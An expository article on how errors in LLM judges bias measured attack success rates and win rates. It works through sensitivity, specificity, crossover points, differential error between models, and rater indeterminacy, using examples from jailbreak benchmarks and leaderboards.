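# Estimating Prevalence with LLM Judges: Bias in Attack Success Rates and Win Rates

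## What a judge-based rate measures

People who evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often need to know how common some attribute is in a model's answers, such as toxicity or real help with a harmful request. Human raters can label the answers, but very often a second language model or a trained classifier, usually called a judge, now does it instead.

Suppose a team sends 1,000 harmful requests to a chat model, each wrapped in an attack meant to get past the model's safety training, and runs a judge over the responses. The judge flags 400 of them as harmful, so the team reports that the attack works 40% of the time. A panel of people reading the same responses might have flagged 300, 400, or 450, and the team cannot tell which from the judge's labels alone.

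### Two rates for one population

Prevalence is the share of outputs in a defined population that have a given attribute. In the example, the population is every response the model would give to requests of this kind under this attack, and the 1,000 responses are a sample from it. The attribute is harmfulness, as defined by the human reference, a stated labelling procedure that specifies the raters, their instructions and the rule for resolving disagreements. The true rate, θ, is the prevalence that this procedure would give over the whole population. The reported rate, p, is the share of outputs that the judge labels positive.

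"True" here means only that a label agrees with a human reference, and human references differ a good deal. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) used the majority vote of three experts. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), one author labelled 1,040 responses under a guideline fixed beforehand, and the paper treats the labels as "one explicit reference" rather than as ground truth. The choice of reference can greatly change a judge's measured agreement "with humans", so any such figure needs to specify which humans. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), one judge's scores for 1,600 text summaries correlate at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

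Two of the most widely quoted numbers in model evaluation are prevalences in this sense, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which the judge labels an attack successful, under a stated rule for counting attempts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks model A's answer over model B's. Here the population consists of pairs of answers and the attribute is "A's is better", but the arithmetic is the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) states that a raw win rate estimates how often the judge picks A, which may differ from how often people would.

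θ is easy to overlook because the standard formula for an ASR leaves it out. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) define the ASR as the average of a classifier's outputs over N test cases, where an output is 1 if the response exhibits the harmful behaviour and 0 if it does not. This definition includes no human labels. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) distinguish the judge from an "oracle" criterion, which can be thought of as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a written policy. They argue that evaluators run the test to learn about the oracle criterion, and that the judge is only a stand-in for it, often a highly imperfect one. In most studies, the human reference is the closest approximation to the oracle.

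Guerdan and colleagues call the gap between the two rates estimation bias, and define it as the judge-based prevalence minus the human-based one. Their definition also covers items that have several acceptable labels; with a single yes-or-no label per item it reduces to

bias = p − θ.

The bias is positive when the judge overestimates the prevalence and negative when it underestimates it. If the panel in the example would have flagged 30% of the population and the judge flags 40%, the bias is +10 percentage points. The effect of a positive bias on the conclusion depends on the attribute. A positive bias in an ASR makes the attack look stronger and the model less safe. A positive bias in the rate at which a medical chatbot shows proper caution makes the model look safer, and one in a win rate makes model A look better relative to model B.

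### Kinds of judge

The oldest judges in research on jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) are lists of refusal phrases. A response counts as a success if it does not begin with one, such as "I'm sorry". *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) notes that this string matching needs almost no resources and is fully reproducible, but that a response can avoid every refusal phrase and still contain nothing useful. Mazeika and colleagues also found that an incidental setting, the number of tokens (word fragments) the target model generates, could by itself change an ASR computed by string matching by up to 30%.

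Fine-tuned classifiers are models that developers have trained further for the labelling task. The HarmBench classifier, built on Meta's Llama 2 13B, takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and returns yes or no. Others, such as OpenAI's moderation service, detect unsafe text in general rather than check whether the response did what the attacker asked. OpenAI's service scores the response without the request, and Wan and colleagues found that it flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

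A prompted chat model is a general-purpose model with written grading instructions. These can be one line asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5, or a long rubric. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have the judge decide whether the model refused, and then rate how specific and how convincing the response is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, they compute

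score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with no content. Turning scores into a rate requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can change the rate a lot. With one set of 1-to-5 judgments, Wan and colleagues got an ASR of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

Win rates come from pairwise judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave a chat model a question and two answers and had it pick the better answer or declare a tie. The models they tested often favoured the first answer, so they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer both times.

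These judges replaced people mostly because of cost. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on five hired labellers and got 1,361 labelled responses, or about $1.84 each. With their automated judge, they could run and score a dozen attacks on 313 requests, about 3,750 responses, in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Of the 76 papers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit bad behaviour) that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used classifiers, 35 used prompted language models and 14 used string matching, often in combination, while 13 used human annotation.

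### Reading a judge's errors off a table

To learn how a judge errs, evaluators need a set of outputs with labels from both the judge and the human reference. Suppose the team in the example pays a panel to label all 1,000 responses, and the two sets of labels compare as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Panel: harmful | Panel: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flagged | 270 | 130 | 400 |
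| Judge: not flagged | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of truly positive outputs that the judge labels positive. In the first column, this is 270 of 300, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly negative outputs that the judge labels negative, here 570 of 700, or 81%. The false positive rate is the remaining 19%. Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged outputs that are truly positive, here 270 of 400, or 67.5%. Accuracy, or agreement, is the share of all outputs on which the judge and the panel agree, here 840 of 1,000, or 84%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.71. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to the human labels.

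Precision and accuracy depend on how common the attribute is, whereas sensitivity and specificity are each computed from only one column. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is applied to a safer model for which the panel would flag 30 responses in 1,000, it catches 27 of them and wrongly flags about 180 others, so precision drops from 67.5% to 13%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a table from work at Meta. The test set held 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. One judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 other responses. Its accuracy was 85%, but it reported a rate of 19.6% when the true rate was 8.3%. A second judge caught only 47 violations but wrongly flagged only 69 responses, so it reported 11.6%. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge because its J is higher (0.61 against 0.49), and a judge with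 a higher J preserves more of a real difference between two models. The second judge would have been better for someone who wanted the rate itself and had no way to correct it.

### Why agreement does not settle the rate

A judge can agree with people on most items and still report the wrong rate, and the table makes it plain why. Write FP for the number of false positives (130 in the invented example), FN for the number of misses (30), and n for the number of outputs. Then on the labelled set

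accuracy = 1 − (FP + FN) / n

bias = (FP − FN) / n.

A judge's accuracy depends on the sum of its false positives and false negatives, while the bias in its measured rate depends on the difference between them. A judge with 90% accuracy has no bias if its errors balance, but its measured rate can be up to 10 points too high or too low if they don't. If the true rate is 5% and all the errors are false positives, the measured rate is 15%, three times the true rate.

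Wan and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a request, against two Llama models and collected 1,040 responses. A human annotator labelled 48 of them as successes, so the true rate for this set was 4.6%. The rates and agreement figures below are calculated from the errors they reported for four judges.

| Judge | Misses | False positives | Agreement | Reported ASR | Bias (points) |
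|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 3.2% | −1.4 |
| String matching | 7 | 27 | 96.7% | 6.5% | +1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 5.6% | +1.0 |

OpenAI Moderation has the lowest agreement of the four and the smallest bias. It found only 13 of the 48 successes, but its 45 false positives brought its total to 58, fairly close to the correct count. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotator on 95.4% of items, more than OpenAI Moderation did, and reported an ASR of zero. Missed successes and false positives can't be relied on to cancel out. When Wan and colleagues split the responses by model, OpenAI Moderation underestimated the ASR for one (3.5%, compared with 4.2% from human labels) and overestimated it for the other (7.7%, compared with 5.0%).

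The same thing happens at moderate rates. On the 300 labelled examples in JailbreakBench, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 90.3% of the time and Llama-3-70B 90.7%. The error rates that Chao and colleagues published imply that the experts marked 110 examples as jailbroken, GPT-4 about 119 and Llama-3-70B about 126. Llama-3-70B therefore had slightly better agreement but a larger bias, at +5.3 percentage points compared with +3.0 for GPT-4. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B for their benchmark and suggested that its low false positive rate might lower measured success rates, but on these examples the judge overestimated the rate. A third of the examples were harmless requests, so the bias may be different in a run of real attacks.

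Precision is also a poor guide to the size of the bias. Mu tested JailbreakBench's grading prompt, with a different model behind it, on 330 responses that contained 73 human-labelled successes, and measured a precision of 64.7%. More than a third of the attacks the judge marked as successful had therefore failed. The published figures imply about 30 false positives and 18 misses. Because the misses offset most of the false positives, the reported ASR was 25.8%, compared with a true rate of 22.1%.

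For win rates, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. But GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether this was self-preference bias.

### Bias and sampling error

A reported rate can also miss the true rate by the luck of the draw. Write p̂ for the rate the judge gives on a sample, and p for the rate it would give over the whole population. The total error then splits in two:

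p̂ − θ = (p̂ − p) + (p − θ).

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second is bias, which does not depend on sample size. With 400 flags in 1,000 responses, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 43%. If the panel's rate over the population would be 30%, that interval misses it, and collecting 100,000 responses only tightens the interval around the wrong number, to between 39.7% and 40.3%. An error bar on a raw judge rate describes uncertainty about p. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about ASR comparisons, where significance tests can account for sampling variation but not systematic mismeasurement.

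Estimating a judge's bias requires human labels, and the estimate has its own sampling error. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), two independent clinicians and the author, also a physician, labeled 50 chatbot answers to medical questions with part of the information deleted. They labeled whether each answer was appropriate, for example because it admitted that something was missing. By majority vote the three doctors credited 54% of the answers, while GPT-5.5 credited 84%. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the majority on 17 answers and was more lenient on 16 of them. Its bias of +30 points has a 95% interval of +17 to +44, so even 50 answers are enough to rule out chance as the whole explanation. A second judge, Grok 4.3, was too lenient on 10 answers and too strict on 4. Its bias of +12 points has an interval of −2 to +27, which is compatible with no bias and also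 with a bias nearly as large as GPT-5.5's. Narrowing that interval much would require doctors to label more answers, even if Grok labeled thousands more.

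## How judge errors change a measured rate

A judge can produce false positives only on truly negative outputs and false negatives only on truly positive ones. The same judge therefore makes a different mix of errors on a safe model than on an unsafe one, because a safe model produces few harmful responses for it to miss. A short formula gives the reported rate from the true rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

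### The misclassification formula

Split the population according to the human reference. A share θ of the outputs is truly positive, and the judge flags a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity. That adds θ × sensitivity to the reported rate. The remaining 1 − θ of the outputs are truly negative, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction of these equal to its false positive rate, 1 − specificity. Every flagged output comes from one of the two groups, so

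p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

In the invented example of the judge and the panel, the 40% that the team reported consists of 27 percentage points from true positives and 13 from false positives.

Epidemiologists used this relation for screening tests decades before there were language models to evaluate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to the share of answers that a judge marks correct. Chouldechova and colleagues apply it to ASRs, and Fiedler applies it to both accuracy and win rates.

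If sensitivity and specificity are averages over the population that the team is measuring, the formula holds exactly by definition. Applying error rates measured on one set of outputs to another, such as a different model's responses, assumes that the rates are the same on both.

Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line:

p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ.

The measured rate rises linearly from the false positive rate, when no outputs are truly positive, to the sensitivity, when all of them are. With a judge that has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the measured attack success rate averages 30% for a model that never complies with a harmful request and 90% for one that always does. Apart from sampling error, every model's measured rate under this judge falls within that range.

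### Where the two errors cancel

Subtracting θ from both sides of the formula gives the bias:

bias = (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) − θ × (1 − sensitivity).

False positives push the rate up and misses push it down. The two cancel at one true rate, the crossover point:

crossover = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

The measured rate equals the true rate at a crossover point, which is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate. Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, for which the crossover is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. This judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it.

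| True rate | From true positives | From false positives | Reported rate | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 27% | 36% | +26 |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 1.5% | 87% | −8 |

The bias also equals (2 − sensitivity − specificity) × (crossover − θ), so an imperfect judge shifts the measured rate from θ towards the judge's crossover, and the shift grows with the distance between the two. Here the shift is 40% of that distance.

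A strict judge has a lower crossover. With sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9, the crossover is 25%, so the judge understates ASRs above 25% and overstates those below it. On a test set where half the responses are harmful, it reports 40%. A team that sees only this result might conclude that the judge is conservative and that real ASRs are, if anything, higher than the ones it reports. But on a well-defended model with a true ASR of 5%, the same judge reports 13%, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The direction of a judge's bias depends on the true rate in the population, so a balanced test set can show the opposite bias from the one in the population that matters.

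### The ratio of sensitivity to precision

Many papers publish a judge's precision and recall but leave out its specificity. Those two figures are enough to find the proportional error on the set where the authors measured them. The true positives, as a share of all outputs, equal sensitivity × θ. They also equal precision × p. Setting the two equal gives

p / θ = sensitivity / precision.

In the invented example this is 0.90 / 0.675, or 1.33, and 40% is indeed 1.33 times 30%.

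The bias disappears only when sensitivity equals precision. Both have the number of true positives as their numerator, so they are equal when there are as many misses as false positives, which is the condition given earlier. High sensitivity and precision don't guarantee this, but they limit the bias. If both are above 90%, the reported rate is within about 11% of the true rate.

The catch is that precision depends on θ. As *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out, for fixed sensitivity and specificity

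precision = θ × sensitivity / (θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)),

which falls towards zero as the attribute becomes rare. A judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.95 has a precision of about 95% on a test set that is half positive. On a population where 1% of outputs are positive, its precision is about 15%.

### Rare attributes

Suppose the judge reads 10,000 responses from a model that gives harmful help 1% of the time. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. The 585 flags give a reported rate of 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate.

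Better sensitivity would slightly increase this bias, since a judge that caught all 100 harmful responses would report 5.95%. Raising the specificity to 0.99 would bring the reported rate down to 1.89%, and the bias would disappear only at a specificity of about 0.999. A specificity that high is hard even to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 truly negative outputs with human labels, and the judge must flag none of them.

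Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work out the same asymmetry for the social platform Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of posts to estimate how much of what users see breaks a policy. Dividing the bias by θ gives the relative bias:

(p − θ) / θ = (1 − specificity) / θ − (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

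A judge with 90% sensitivity misses a tenth of true positives, which lowers the reported rate by at most a tenth of the true rate. The relative error from false positives grows without limit as the true rate θ shrinks, because θ is in the denominator. If the true rate and the false positive rate are both 0.1% and sensitivity is 90%, about half of all flags are false and the reported rate is 90% too high. For this reason, the Pinterest team tunes its labelling prompts for the lowest false positive rate that keeps sensitivity acceptable.

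*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same problem at MagicSchool, an educational AI company that runs 21 automated judges on its products. Once real failures had become rare, even a 1% false positive rate was enough for false positives to outnumber them. The problem gets worse in jailbreak tests that allow many attempts and count the attack as successful if any response is flagged.

Judge errors also make improvements look smaller when the attribute is rare. If a new defence halves the true rate in the example from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate falls from 5.85% to 5.43%. A reader who saw only the judge's figures would think the defence had reduced the rate by 7%.

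When an attribute is very common, misses bias the measured rate more than false positives do. If an attack truly works 99% of the time, the same judge gives a measured rate of about 89%.

### Comparisons under shared errors

Evaluators often care less about a rate than about which of two models has the higher one. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, its false positive rate drops out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

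p₁ − p₂ = J × (θ₁ − θ₂).

As long as J is positive, a judge can be badly wrong about every model's rate and still put the models in the right order. This is the best argument for using raw judge rates. But the differences between models shrink. With J at 0.6, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6.

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of outputs needed to detect a difference grows roughly with 1/J², so an evaluator needs about 2.8 times as many outputs with a judge at J = 0.6 as with a perfect judge, and about 25 times as many at J = 0.2. Judge labels are cheap enough that evaluators can often afford this, so shared error is a tolerable problem for rankings.

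### Differential error

The argument fails if the judge errs differently on the two models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other.

The error rates follow from these figures. With half the responses truly harmful, 80% accuracy means that sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.6, and a reported rate of 46% means that sensitivity and the false positive rate add up to 0.92. Sensitivity is therefore 0.76 and the false positive rate is 0.16. For the other system, the same steps give a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30.

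| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge discriminates equally well on both systems but is more likely to say yes to B's responses, whether or not yes is correct. Neither accuracy nor J reveals this difference. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models under comparison, but warns that a difference near zero is necessary, not sufficient, for treating the judge's errors on them as the same. In this example, the difference in J is exactly zero, yet the reported 14-point gap is entirely due to judge error.

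In general, writing FPR for the false positive rate,

p₁ − p₂ = J₂ × (θ₁ − θ₂) + θ₁ × (sensitivity₁ − sensitivity₂) + (1 − θ₁) × (FPR₁ − FPR₂).

The term with J₂ is the real difference, shrunk as before. The other two terms come from differences in the judge's error rates between the models, and they remain even when the models have the same true rate. The ranking reverses when the sum of those two terms has the opposite sign to the J₂ term and is larger in magnitude. For rare attributes, almost all of this risk comes from differences in the false positive rate. If two models both have a true rate of 1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 on both but a false positive rate of 5% on one and 3% on the other, the measured rates are 5.85% and 3.87%.

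A judge's errors may plausibly depend on the model or the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an earlier jailbreak study in which two kinds of judge often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, while such false positives were rare on other models. They also suggest that attacks which append strings of gibberish may cause the target model to produce odd, off-topic text. Some judges count such text as a successful jailbreak, which inflates the attack's measured success rate.

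Fiedler found a complete reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. A larger model, Mistral Large, judged whether that reasoning, with the final answer removed, led to the correct choice. The benchmark's answer key served in place of a human reference.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
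| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| Reported accuracy | 69.9% | 82.6% |

Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the judge scored it 12.7 points lower (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but rejected a quarter of Gemma's. In the formula, the real difference contributes about +2 points, the gap in sensitivity −18.5 and the gap in false positive rates +1. The total of about −16 is a little larger in size than the observed −12.7, which can easily happen when the error rates come from a separate, smaller set of questions.

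Differential error can also exaggerate a true difference. On engineering questions, the same judge put Gemma's lead at 9.3 points when the true lead was 1.2. Shared errors can't exaggerate a difference, because J is never greater than 1. Sometimes differential errors cancel. On law questions, the judge put two models' accuracies at 72% and 70% when the true accuracies were 33% and 31%, but its estimate of the gap was within a tenth of a point. J was below 0.2 for both models, so shared errors would have shrunk the gap to less than half a point, and Fiedler therefore attributes the accurate estimate to luck.

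Something similar can happen with judges that give scores. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples, each a raw and a cleaned-up version of the same program. Both preferred the cleaned-up version in nearly every pair, but the gap between the judge's scores for the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. Almost all of the disagreement was about how bad the raw versions were. With only one human rater, this is weak evidence about which of them was wrong, but checking only which version each preferred would have missed the disagreement.

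### Win rates and the pull towards 50%

For a win rate, "positive" means that people prefer model A's answer. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks A when people do, and specificity is how often it picks B when people do. Which model gets the letter A is arbitrary, so a judge with no leaning towards either model might be expected to err equally often in both directions. Call its accuracy a. The formula becomes

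reported win rate = a × θ + (1 − a) × (1 − θ),

and the crossover is 50%. With 80% accuracy, a true win rate of 70% appears as 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, which is 62%. The distance from 50% shrinks by the factor 2a − 1, here from 20 points to 12. The winner stays the same, and its lead looks smaller.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reaches the same algebra by modeling a language model as tossing a coin on some fraction of its choices and following a stable preference on the rest. A judge that tosses a coin 40% of the time, and otherwise picks what people would pick, is right 80% of the time and also turns a true rate of 70% into a measured rate of 62%.

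Leaderboards usually convert win rates into ratings. In the Bradley-Terry model, each LLM has a strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the standard conversion to the Elo scale: a win rate w corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)) points. A 70% win rate gives a lead of 147 points, and a 62% win rate gives 85.

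| True win rate | True lead (points) | Reported win rate at 80% accuracy | Reported lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 53% | 21 |
| 70% | 147 | 62% | 85 |
| 90% | 382 | 74% | 182 |
| 99% | 798 | 79.4% | 234 |

The compression is most severe at the top of the scale. The win rate measured with this judge cannot exceed 80%, so the measured lead in a direct comparison cannot exceed 241 points, no matter how consistently people prefer one model.

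*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) explains why such errors hurt a fitted ranking. When two items are almost equal, a wrong verdict is nearly as likely as the right one under the Bradley-Terry model, and these errors do not bias the ranking. A judge that gets lopsided pairs wrong compresses the scale and produces a worse ranking from the same number of comparisons. A judge with a flat 20% error rate makes many errors on lopsided pairs. A judge that errs only on close pairs could agree with people just as often overall and do much less harm.

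Real judges' errors can be far from symmetric. In one of the comparisons in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged Claude 4 Opus against Gemini 2.5 Pro with an estimated sensitivity of 0.81 and specificity of 0.50. Those figures put the crossover at about 72%. If people were evenly split between the two models, Claude's measured win rate would be about 65%. The raw win rate in the experiment was also too high.

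A leaning like this can reorder the models on a leaderboard. Lee and colleagues ranked six chat models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. They repeated this on 100 random subsets, each holding 90% of the data. Raw verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash never reproduced the human order, while those from Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 7% of subsets and those from GPT-4.1 in 86%. The two closest models in the human ranking were almost 6 points apart. The subsets overlap heavily, so they are not 100 independent tests. Still, if the judge had a positive J and error rates shared by all the models, only sampling noise could have changed the order.

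In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests among nine systems. Agreement with the human ranking, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones), ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. With nine systems, τ alone cannot separate systematic from random error, but the judges' leanings can. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's systems about 25 points higher than the voters did, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored them 11 points lower. Luna had the worst ranking of the five, but it ran with its reasoning turned off, so the result may reflect that setting more than the model.

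### Why more judged items do not help

Because bias does not shrink with sample size, an interval around the raw rate is less likely to contain the true rate as the sample grows. The earlier judge, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, turns a true rate of 50% into a measured rate of 60%. With 100 outputs, the usual 95% interval includes 50% a little under half the time. With 400 outputs it does so about 2% of the time, and with 1,000 almost never. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates, with 1,000 outputs per run, and the interval's coverage was close to zero at all but a few of those rates.

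When a judge's error rates differ between two systems, a larger sample can make the resulting false difference statistically significant. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, a standard test has roughly an even chance of declaring the false difference between 46% and 60% significant at the 5% level with 100 responses from each system, and is almost certain to do so with 1,000.

Han and Kim looked for this effect by drawing repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each of the 23 pairs of systems on which voters had a clear preference, meaning a win rate at least 10 points from 50%. Human votes settled on the right winner for all 23 pairs within 100 votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, fewer than the voters needed on several of them. Symmetric error would have made the winner harder to identify, so these two judges were not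 just adding noise to human votes. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to settle on the voters' choice at any sample size for 8 pairs, and GPT-6 Luna failed for 16. Thousands of verdicts might have corrected the result for some of those pairs, if the judge's rate was on the correct side of 50% but very close to it. If the rate was on the wrong side, more verdicts would only have made the wrong winner look more certain.

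Asking the same judge about the same item several times removes only the randomness in its answers. In Han and Kim's repeat runs, Flash-Lite gave the same verdict every time, so averaging its answers would have changed nothing. Mistral Large judged each of Fiedler's test answers five times and still ranked the two models in the wrong order on biology. With good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator can invert the formula to recover θ, but those estimates have to come from human labels. A comparison between models requires separate estimates for each model unless there is evidence that the judge's error rates are the same for both.

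## When human raters have no single right answer

Calculating a judge's bias requires one correct human label for each output, but a careful rater can defend more than one label for some outputs. The comment "Nice work, genius" may be friendly teasing from a colleague or an insult from a stranger. A rater who sees only the text may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call rating indeterminacy. Unlike a mistake, which a rater can correct on a second reading, indeterminacy remains when the rater rereads the text. Most labelling forms still accept only one answer.

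*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, separates two reasons there may be no single right answer. An item is ambiguous when there is too little context to tell what the speaker meant, as with the comment above. A task is vague when it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Win rates have the same problem, since a rater may prefer one answer for its brevity and the other for its detail.

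### From a rater's opinion to a label

In the model Guerdan and colleagues propose, each rater has a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable for the item. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both. A forced-choice form makes the rater pick one option from the set. Raters with one option in their set pick that one, and a fraction q of the raters with both pick yes.

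Write a for the share of raters whose set is only yes, b for the share who accept both, and c for the share whose set is only no. Then

share choosing yes = a + q × b

share choosing no = c + (1 − q) × b.

The full model adds a step before the forced choice, in which a rater may mistakenly report a different set from the one they would settle on after reflection.

The evaluator then has to combine the raters' answers, and most studies keep only the most common one. An evaluator can instead keep the share of raters who chose yes, which is a + q × b. If the form let raters tick every reasonable option, the evaluator can keep the share who accept yes, which is a + b. A threshold then turns the share into a label. With a threshold of 50%, an item counts as toxic if at least half the raters chose (or accepted) "toxic". The prevalence is the share of items that reach the threshold.

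### What forced-choice answers leave out

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers identify the share of raters with each response set only when the task is fully specified, meaning every possible response set contains exactly one option. They assume that raters make no errors and that each option can be a response set by itself.

An evaluator can't tell from forced choices how many raters accept both options, even if the evaluator knows how those raters choose. Suppose that 55% of raters choose yes, and that raters who accept both options are known to toss a coin. If a is the share who accept only yes and b is the share who accept both, then a + b/2 = 55%, and many values of a and b satisfy this equation.

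| Only yes | Both | Only no | Choose yes | Accept yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| 25% | 60% | 15% | 55% | 85% |

The general proof counts equations and unknowns. A form gives one equation per option, and each response set is one unknown. If every set has a single option, the two numbers match and each answer reveals its set. Any set with two or more options adds an unknown but no equation. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because they only make the measurement of the 55% more precise.

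Forced-choice answers can hide a disagreement between a judge and people because they don't show when a rater would accept both options. In an example from an appendix to the paper, 40% of people accept only yes, 50% accept only no, and 10% accept both but choose no when forced to pick. A judge, asked repeatedly, accepts only no 60% of the time and both options 40% of the time, and it always chooses yes when it accepts both. People and the judge therefore each choose yes 40% of the time, and their forced-choice answers match. But 50% of people accept yes, compared with 40% of the judge's answers. If an item counts as positive when at least 50% of responses accept yes, this item is positive for people and negative for the judge.

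### The same judge with two different biases

If 40% of raters accept only yes on an item, 30% accept both answers, and 30% accept only no, the share who choose yes can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how the raters who accept both answers choose.

| How the middle group chooses | Share choosing yes | Label at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All no | 40% | No |
| A quarter yes | 47.5% | No |
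| Half yes | 55% | Yes |
| All yes | 70% | Yes |

The label changes once a third of the middle group choose yes. A small edit to the instructions, such as adding "if in doubt, flag it", could cause that without changing anyone's view of the item.

Suppose 1,000 outputs consist of 200 that everyone calls toxic, 600 that nobody calls toxic, and 200 like this item. A judge that flags all of the first group, none of the second and half of the third gives a toxicity rate of 30%.

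| | Middle group chooses no | Middle group chooses yes |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 40% |
| Reported rate | 30% | 30% |
| Bias (points) | +10 | −10 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 75% |
| Specificity | 87.5% | 100% |

The judge's labels and its agreement with the human labels are the same in both columns, but it overestimates the rate in one and underestimates it in the other. A statistical correction that treats the human labels as truth would bring the estimate to 20% or 40%, depending on which human labels it uses.

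Suppose that, across a set of comparisons, 40% of raters prefer model A's answer, 30% prefer model B's, and 30% could choose either. If raters must pick one, model A's win rate can fall anywhere from 40% to 70%, which is equivalent to being between 70 Elo points behind and 147 ahead. If the form allows ties, counting each as half a win gives 55%, and dropping them gives 57%. Two careful teams could therefore publish human win rates 30 percentage points apart even if their raters had the same opinions of the answers.

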